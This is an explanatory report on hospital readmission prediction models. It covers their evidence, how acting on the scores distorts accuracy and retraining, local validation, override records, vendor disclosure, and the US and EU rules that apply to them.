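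The fall in readmissions among high-risk patients may not reflect prevention either. If the tool labelled 25 percent of patients as high-risk instead of 17 percent, the extra patients probably had lower risks, which would reduce the group's readmission rate whatever the staff did. Romero-Brufau and colleagues say that other improvement projects may have contributed. Staff complained that the tool often gave the same recommendations for very different patients. The researchers think the label and the team discussions it prompted helped more than the recommendations did.

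### Epic's model at Duke

*Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical* (Gallagher, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) covers 112,409 discharges from Duke's three hospitals in 2018 and 2019, after the hospitals introduced Epic's model. They labelled the top quarter of scores high risk because staff thought they could help about that many patients.

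The readmission rate stayed at 10 to 12 percent throughout, but without a comparison group or a rate from before the launch, we can't tell whether the score helped. At the main hospital, patients who received support had an average score of 19.8, compared with 14.1 for the others, but staff would probably have arranged more support for sicker patients even without the score. The most common form of support was transport, which seems unlikely to prevent many readmissions.

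### High risk and likely benefit

A patient's benefit from support is her readmission risk multiplied by the share of readmissions like hers that the support prevents. A readmission model estimates only the risk. Po and colleagues make this point about their own model in Taiwan, which they kept hidden from clinicians, and say that care triggered by its scores still needs a controlled test.

Alkayali, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, show how much depends on the second number. They studied 617,841 discharges from Mayo Clinic hospitals. Of the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, 74.3 percent returned within 30 days. The number of patients a hospital must support to prevent one readmission is

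1 / (share who return × share of those returns prevented) = 1 / (0.743 × 0.20) = 6.7

Alkayali and colleagues make clear that the 20 percent is an assumption. It may be least realistic for these patients, because the study seems to count planned returns, which home visits would not and should not prevent. If support prevented only 5 percent of their returns, the hospital would have to support 27 of them to prevent one return. It would do better to support patients with a 20 percent risk if support prevented a quarter of their returns, because it would then have to support only 20 patients to prevent one.

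Support also has to reach patients before they return to the hospital. In the Mayo data, 47 percent of returns happened within a week and 68 percent within two weeks. If Swiss patients returned at a similar pace, the second phone call in Donzé and colleagues' trial came too late for about two in three of those who returned.

Many patients return because their disease progresses. Donzé and colleagues cite an estimate that 30 percent of readmissions are preventable. In their trial, 43 percent of patients had active cancer, and cancer was the main diagnosis in 21 percent of readmissions. *Externally Validated Machine Learning Models for 30-/90-/180-Day Unplanned Readmission* cites a randomised trial of remote support in advanced cancer in which the two groups had nearly equal readmission rates, 27.7 and 29.2 percent.

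### Readmissions that are the right care

During the Swiss phone calls, nurses advised about three in ten patients to see a doctor because of new or worsening symptoms. Some of those patients may have needed a hospital bed, and the calls may have got them admitted sooner. Medicare's penalty programme would still count such a readmission against the hospital. Havranek, Bosancic and colleagues (2026), in *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding*, point out that official rates of unplanned readmission don't separate preventable readmissions from the rest.

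*Effect of Implementing Discharge Readiness Assessment in Adult Medical-Surgical Units* was a randomised trial of checks on whether patients were ready to leave hospital. On wards where readmissions were already low, one version of the checks raised readmissions by 2.6 percentage points but cut emergency and observation visits by 2.3 points. About as many patients came back in total, but more of them were admitted, so looking at readmissions alone would be misleading. The change could reflect worse care or more suitable care, and it isn't possible to tell which from the rates.

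Support can also help patients without changing readmissions. Donzé and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which a similar programme reduced harmful events after discharge but not unplanned readmissions. A hospital that judged the programme by readmissions alone would have cancelled it despite this benefit.

### What this means for a patient with a rare disease

Even if his high score is correct, the young man with the heart defect may get support designed for other patients. The Swiss nurses handed out information on the most common chronic conditions, and the La Crosse tool recommended much the same things for most patients. An appointment with a family doctor who has never treated his condition may do little to help him. A quick way to reach his cardiologist would probably help more, but none of these studies tested that.

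Readmission could also be the safest response, for example if his heart rhythm changes a week after surgery. Support that taught him to recognise the change would make readmission more likely.

A false low score may then harm him less than it first appears, because the standard package he misses might not have helped. The harm is greater if staff also use the score to decide whether to discuss his case. At La Crosse, the purple dot prompted that discussion, and a patient without a dot might have gone home before anyone thought to call his cardiologist.

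### Correct scores that look wrong

If support works, it makes correct high scores look too high. Suppose 100 patients each have a 45 percent risk of readmission without support, and the model correctly scores them at 45. The hospital gives home visits to everyone who scores 40 or more, and the visits prevent one in five readmissions, so 36 patients return instead of 45. Someone who compared scores with outcomes would conclude that the model overestimates risk by 9 percentage points.

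At La Crosse, the readmission rate among high-risk patients fell from 43 to 34 percent, which Romero-Brufau and colleagues treat as a success. A statistician monitoring the model would see the same change as a 9-point drop in its positive predictive value and might recommend replacing the model.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out what a change in AUC means when people act on a model. They analysed a simple case with two groups of patients and a hospital that had previously treated everyone alike. If the hospital used to support nobody and now supports high-risk patients, a falling AUC means that the support helps. The patients with high scores return less often, so they become harder to tell apart from the rest. A rising AUC means that the support is harming them.

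If the hospital used to phone everyone and now phones only high-risk patients, a falling AUC instead means that low-risk patients are returning more often because they no longer get a useful call. The same fall in AUC could therefore result from patients doing better or doing worse.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before a hospital acts on it and afterwards, acting on it has not changed outcomes. At Duke, the calibration slope, which is 1 when scores are neither too extreme nor too cautious, was between 0.97 and 1.07 while staff were using the score. That fits with the support having had little effect. It is only a hint, because a good slope doesn't guarantee good calibration, and staff may have supported much the same patients before the launch.

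### Retraining on patients who had support

If the hospital in the example retrains its model on recent patients, the new version estimates these 100 patients' risk at 36 percent. That is below the 40 percent threshold, so the next 100 patients like them get no visits.

| Version of the model | Score | Home visits | Returned, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | Yes | 36 |
| Retrained once | 36% | No | 45 |
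| Retrained twice | 45% | Yes | 36 |

The patients' underlying risk never changes, but every second version of the model withholds support from them, and nine more of them return.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, proved that repeated retraining can lead to this kind of oscillation. In their example, a drug makes emergency admission more likely, and doctors stop prescribing it to patients with high scores. The next model is trained on the original prescriptions and the later outcomes, so it underestimates the drug's danger.

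Scores can also settle at a misleading value if support increases gradually with the score instead of starting at a threshold. Suppose visits prevent a share of readmissions equal to half the score. Each new version of the model then learns

New score = 0.45 × (1 − 0.5 × old score)

The score starts at 45 percent, falls to 35, then rises to 37 and stays close to that. This final score correctly predicts outcomes for patients who get the support it triggers. A nurse who read it as the risk without support would underestimate that risk by 8 percentage points, and might cancel the visits that were keeping the patient's risk down.

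Liley and colleagues discuss training new models on a hold-out set, a group of patients whose care the score doesn't influence. Some of those patients would miss support that might have helped, though the Swiss result makes this easier to defend. A hold-out set would work poorly for rare diseases. Cleveland Clinic discharges about 720 patients with congenital anomalies a year, so a 10 percent hold-out would include about 72 of them, and about seven of those would be readmitted.

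*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops a method that doesn't withhold support from anyone who qualifies for it. Researchers compare patients who score just above the threshold with those who score just below it, such as patients with scores of 41 and 39. These patients have almost the same risk but get different care, so a difference in their outcomes suggests that the care had an effect. The method allows for a model or threshold that changes over time. But it measures the effect only near the threshold, and it fails if clinicians can adjust the inputs to move a patient across.

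### Why outcomes can hide a good override

Support also makes it hard to tell whether an override was right. Suppose 100 men like the widower whose wife used to sort his tablets each score 12 percent, but their nurses believe the true risk is 35 percent and arrange visits. If the nurses are right and the visits prevent one in five readmissions, 28 of the men return, and the hospital can see that 12 percent was too low.

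Now suppose a pharmacist sorts the men's tablets so well that losing their wives' help no longer matters. Then only 12 men are readmitted, as the model predicted. A manager who compared the scores with the outcomes would conclude that the nurses had wasted 100 sets of visits, although those visits had prevented 23 readmissions. A nurse's override therefore looks more like a mistake the better the support solves the problem she identified.

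The results of downward overrides can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose doctors cancel visits for 100 patients who score 45 percent because they think the true risk is lower, and 36 return. Among patients with the same score who kept their visits, 36 in 100 also return, but 45 in 100 would have returned without the visits. The doctors were therefore right that their patients had a lower risk, even though the equal return rates make the two groups look the same.

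### What is known about harm to unusual patients

Researchers have measured how accurate readmission scores are for some unusual patients, but accuracy alone does not show whether patients were harmed. For example, Duke researchers found that Epic's scores were no better than chance for patients on home antibiotics, but they did not examine whether any patient missed useful care because of a low score.

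Gallagher and colleagues' report on Duke has similar figures for oncology. At the main hospital, about half of the cancer patients in the analysis had the high-risk label. Of the labelled patients, 26 percent returned, compared with 22 percent of the whole group. If staff could visit only the labelled patients, they would be choosing almost at random. The report doesn't connect the label to what happened to individual patients.

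The Swiss trial excluded patients who spoke neither German nor French, patients who had no telephone, and another 644 who had cognitive impairment or could not consent. Its result therefore doesn't apply to many of the people who might struggle most after discharge. None of the four outcome studies counted patients who lost support because of a false low score, or tracked what happened to them.

Such harm would be hard to detect in a hospital's overall readmission rate. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 discharged patients are unusual and have a true risk of 30 percent, and half of them miss visits because their scores are too low. If visits prevent one in five readmissions, the errors cause six extra readmissions. At a rate of 17 percent, the hospital has about 1,700 readmissions, and that number typically varies by about 38 through chance alone.

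## What should hospitals check, record and disclose?

Before staff see any scores, a hospital should test the model on its own patients and write down which groups it could not test. Once staff use the scores, the hospital should record each override and what happened to the patient. American hospitals will have to ask vendors for more of the information they need after 28 December 2026, when a federal rule requiring software companies to disclose it ends.

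### A silent trial before launch

In a silent trial, the software scores real patients before they leave, but staff don't see the results. NYUTron's 2022 trial in New York worked this way. Unlike a test on old records, a silent trial gives the model only the data available at that moment, when some blood results are missing and the billing codes haven't been entered. And because nobody acts on the scores, a correct score can't look too high just because support prevented the readmission.

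The hospital should fix the model version, the threshold and the time of scoring in advance, so that nobody can later choose the combination that makes the model look best. It should then wait until 30 days after the last discharge and count readmissions, including those to other hospitals if it can get the data. It should check the AUC and calibration, and also how many patients score above the threshold each day, because staff may not be able to help them all.

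In 2016, the statisticians Collins, Ogundimu and Altman recommended testing a prediction model on at least 100 patients who had the outcome, and ideally 200 or more. At a readmission rate of 17 percent, a hospital would need about 1,180 discharges to have 200 readmissions. A hospital with 10,000 discharges a year would reach that number in about six weeks.

A silent trial is also the best time to ask clinicians for their own ratings, as the Parkland researchers did, because clinicians can't see the model's scores. The hospital can then check whether those ratings improve this model's predictions. It can't learn from the trial whether acting on the scores helps patients.

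### How little a year of data shows about a rare group

A score can work well overall but fail for one group, as Cleveland Clinic's did for patients with congenital anomalies. The hospital should repeat the check by main diagnosis, age, race, language, insurance and destination after discharge, and for patients with missing inputs. Rare groups are the hardest to check because they have few returns. Cleveland's 11 hospitals together had about 72 returns a year among patients with congenital anomalies, an average of six or seven per hospital. The table uses Hanley and McNeil's formula for the AUC and a standard formula for the return rate.

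| Data on congenital anomalies | Discharges | Returned | 95 percent interval for the return rate | 95 percent interval around an AUC of 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average hospital, one year | 65 | 7 | 5–21% | 0.31–0.77 |
| All 11 hospitals, one year | 718 | 72 | 8–12% | 0.47–0.61 |
| All 11 hospitals, four years | 2,873 | 288 | 9–11% | 0.50–0.58 |

A single hospital could not tell a useless score from a good one after a year. It would need about 15 years to record 100 readmissions.

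Calibration is almost as hard to check. Suppose the 65 patients had an average score of 18 percent, which predicts about 12 returns, and seven came back. Even if the scores were correct, seven or fewer patients would return about 8 percent of the time, so this large gap is only weak evidence that the scores are too high.

Checking many groups can produce false alarms. If a hospital tests 40 groups for which the score works well, about two will still look significantly wrong by chance at the usual 5% significance level. When one small group gives a surprising result, the hospital should collect more data, from earlier years or from other hospitals that use the same model, before it changes anything.

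### Patients the score is not meant for

The hospital should keep a written list of the patients for whom staff should not rely on the score, and why. The woman going home after a caesarean belongs on Cleveland's list because the score's developers left out labour and delivery. Duke could list patients on home antibiotics because a test there found the score no better than chance for them. The young man with the heart defect would be on most hospitals' lists because nobody has enough data to tell whether the score works for patients like him.

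Different reasons call for different responses. More data could take the young man's group off the list, but the antibiotics result calls for a different model or no model at all. Each entry should also list another way for patients to enter the support programme, such as a referral from the ward nurse.

The list and the model both need a review date, though published experience gives only a rough guide to how soon. The Cleveland model's AUC held steady for four years, whereas ClinicLLM's fell to near chance at one hospital on notes from the following months. It seems reasonable to review both every year, and also whenever the vendor changes the model, the hospital changes its record system or a new support programme starts. After launch, reviewers also need to know which patients received support.

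### A checklist for bias

A hospital can look for some problems without waiting for enough outcomes. Wang, Landers and colleagues (2022), in *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, propose three steps:

1. Define what the model predicts, how staff will use it and which groups it might disadvantage.
2. Collect the published evidence on how well it works, including in those groups.
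3. Answer 11 questions about six sources of bias: the outcome chosen, the design of the model, the training population, the way inputs are measured, missing tests in subgroups, and the way people use the score.

The team tried the checklist on four logistic regression models that predict readmission, for an imaginary hospital concerned about Black patients and poorer patients.

| Model | Overall finding | Particular concern |
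|---|---|---|
| LACE | Among the most possible sources of bias | Only four inputs, and mixed evidence for the usual high-risk cut-off of 10 |
| HOSPITAL | Among the most possible sources of bias | Only seven inputs |
| Johns Hopkins ACG, a commercial system | Most uncertainty | Developers used insurance claims, but many hospitals feed it health records |
| HATRIX | Fewest concerns | Predicts all readmissions, not only unplanned ones |

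The concern about Johns Hopkins ACG involves a fault that a hospital could miss. Insurance claims list the prescriptions a patient has filled, while a health record lists every prescription a doctor has written. Black patients fill fewer of their prescriptions on average than White patients, so switching between these sources changes the model's inputs more for Black patients.

All four models predict hospital use, which depends on insurance and access to care as well as on illness. A patient who can't easily get to hospital may look healthier than she is. Counting emergency visits can overstate a patient's illness, because Black and poorer patients more often use emergency departments for routine care and LACE adds a point for each recent visit, up to four. A patient with 8 points from other items would reach 11 after three such visits. Hospitals can use the checklist to identify both problems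 but not to tell which is larger.

Wang and colleagues found no study that had tested any of the four models for differences by race or social position, and they said their ratings don't show which model is fairest. HATRIX could have the fewest concerns in those ratings and still be badly calibrated for Black patients at a particular hospital. The checklist is most useful for deciding which local tests to run. It was written with race and poverty in mind, but two of its questions also fit other unusual patients. The question of whether the training data represent the hospital's patients applies to the young man with the heart defect, and the question of who is more likely to have missing inputs applies to visitors from other states.

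### A usable record of overrides

A hospital can learn from overrides only if it records more than the final decision. The widower's record, for example, might contain the following.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Score, threshold and model version | 12 percent, threshold 25 percent, version 3 |
| Flag shown, with its reason | None |
| Nurse's rating before she saw the score | High risk |
| Reason for the override | His wife, who managed his medicines, has died |
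| Action, and whether it took place | Three home visits arranged, two completed |
| Outcome within 30 days, at any hospital | No return |

Health record software may already collect some of this information. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists six items that certified software had to be able to export as feedback on decision support: the intervention, the action taken, the user, the date, the location and any comments. The list omits the score, the clinician's earlier judgement and the outcome, which a hospital needs to tell whether an override was right.

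To judge a reason for overriding the model, the hospital compares patients who have it with patients who have the same score but not the reason. Suppose the model gives a score of 12 percent to men who have lost the person managing their medicines. If their true risk is 35 percent, the hospital needs about 20 of them for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If their true risk is 17 percent, it needs about 360. The hospital can therefore use its records to confirm a large effect on risk fairly quickly, but a small one may stay uncertain for years.

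These numbers apply only if support has no effect on readmissions. If home visits prevent one in five of the men's readmissions, the hospital needs about 40 men instead of 20, and it needs more if the visits prevent a larger share.

Selective recording also biases the data. A nurse may write down "lost his wife's help" only for widowers who also look frail, so risk caused by frailty is attributed to the lost help. Other widowers are missing from the record because nobody asked who sorts their tablets. The hospital could reduce this bias by asking a random sample of patients the same short question, whatever their score, and following them all. When it has more suitable patients than places for visits, it could also choose randomly among those with similar scores and reasons. Comparing the two groups would show how high the risk was without visits and how much the visits helped.

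Having to justify an override can discourage clinicians from making good ones as well as bad ones, so letting them click a reason in a short list is probably better than making them fill in a text box.

Even a simple count of how often clinicians overrule software can reveal disagreements that would otherwise go unnoticed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the software approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after clinician review. The clinicians therefore reversed more than half of the software's non-approvals, though the count doesn't prove that they were right.

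### What vendors document

A hospital that buys a model depends on the vendor for facts it can't easily find out, such as which patients the developers excluded. *Assessment of adherence to reporting guidelines by commonly used clinical prediction models* (Lu, Callahan and Patel, 2022) checked 12 of Epic's model briefs, including one for the second version of its readmission model, against published reporting guidelines.

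| Information | Briefs that gave it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| AUC | 12 |
| Positive predictive value | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 5 |
| Specificity | 1 |
| Check for inputs that correlate with protected characteristics | 1 |
| Calibration plot | 0 |

These briefs showed hospitals how well each model ranked patients but included no calibration plots. They date from 2016 to 2021, and Epic may have improved them since.

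### The end of the federal disclosure rule

From January 2025, the US government required more disclosure about predictive tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its intended use and population, known limits, training data and performance. The rule covered readmission scores because its definition, quoted in DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023), includes any technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, however low the risk.

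ONC has repealed these requirements in its final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, which aims to reduce the burden on software developers. The government published the rule on 28 October, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* lists 28 December 2026 as the effective date for most of it. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools and keep that information up to date.

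ONC argued for the repeal on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that complying discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic accepts the point about clinicians but notes that most public comments opposed the repeal. Some did so because the real readers are the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. That objection is persuasive because someone has to read the 31 facts to write the list of patients the score is not meant for, even if a nurse planning a discharge has no time to.

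Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again with every update. For unusual patients, the most useful additions would be calibration by subgroup, how the software fills in missing values, and which hospitals' admissions it counts. A large health system can probably insist on these terms, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and fewer patients for its own test of the model.

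### When the FDA treats a score as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. Under American law, software for clinicians escapes this if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in guidance that is not legally binding:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
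2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports a clinician's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without directing them.
4. It lets the clinician review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain description of the intended patients, the inputs, the training data and the test results, including groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. The screen should also flag missing or unexpected values for the individual patient. This would alert a nurse that the woman visiting Ohio has no albumin result. It would not reveal that her count of zero past admissions is wrong unless the software also explained that it counts only admissions to the health system's own hospitals.

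The FDA's guidance doesn't mention 30-day readmission, and it treats the closest examples differently. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. But it does classify software as a device if it predicts hospital admission for heart failure from data such as daily heart rate and oxygen levels, partly because such decisions are urgent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has still not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

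A score that helps staff plan home visits over the coming week is probably closer to the transplant example, provided they can see what it is based on. The same score could be closer to the heart failure example if doctors use it to decide whether a patient goes home this afternoon. Models that read notes may also have trouble meeting the fourth condition. In another example, the FDA treats software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram as a device because it doesn't properly disclose its inputs or show which variables mattered most. A readmission score from a language model would have the same weakness if shown only as a number. Cleveland's list of factors that raise or lower each patient's risk partly avoids this.

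### The non-discrimination rule

A separate federal rule, under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, forbids hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The rule covers paper tools as well as software, so it almost certainly applies to readmission scores, including LACE. Epic's model uses age, and Cleveland's has an item for language barriers and impaired cognition, so hospitals should check both for the risk of discrimination.

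*Nonalgorithmic* describes this rule as the only federal minimum left for tools that the FDA doesn't review. But ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) presented the disclosures as a way to help clinicians comply with the rule, and urged them to tell developers, "show me the source attributes!" Hospitals therefore still have to look for discrimination while losing their right to some of the evidence.

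### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The Act also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

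Whether a readmission score counts as high-risk depends on its purpose. A score is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment under EU law, as software that informs treatment decisions likely does. A score might also be high-risk if a public hospital uses it to decide who is eligible for a service such as home visits. A score used only to forecast how many beds the hospital will need probably falls into neither category.

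Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply to listed uses, such as eligibility for public services, from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until, at the latest, December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for medical devices. Hospitals should confirm which dates are in force before making plans.

### Legal responsibility for following or rejecting a score

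No published court ruling appears to involve a clinician who followed or rejected a readmission score. In general, an American patient who sues for malpractice has to show that the care fell below the professional standard and caused the harm. Neither following the score nor overriding it determines by itself whether the clinician was negligent.

The closest evidence on how jurors might react is a 2021 experiment by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer. About 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who had harmed a patient after accepting or rejecting an AI system's advice about a drug dose. Accepting the advice made the doctor look more reasonable than rejecting it when the system recommended standard care, but rejecting a recommendation for unusual care gave no similar protection. If jurors think about readmission in the same way, a doctor takes the greatest legal risk when she withholds ordinary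 support that was recommended on the basis of the score. Recording a specific reason at the time would help her explain that decision.

Even so, a patient could find it hard to win such a case. Many American courts require proof that better care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If home visits prevent only one in five readmissions, most patients who were readmitted without them would have been readmitted anyway.
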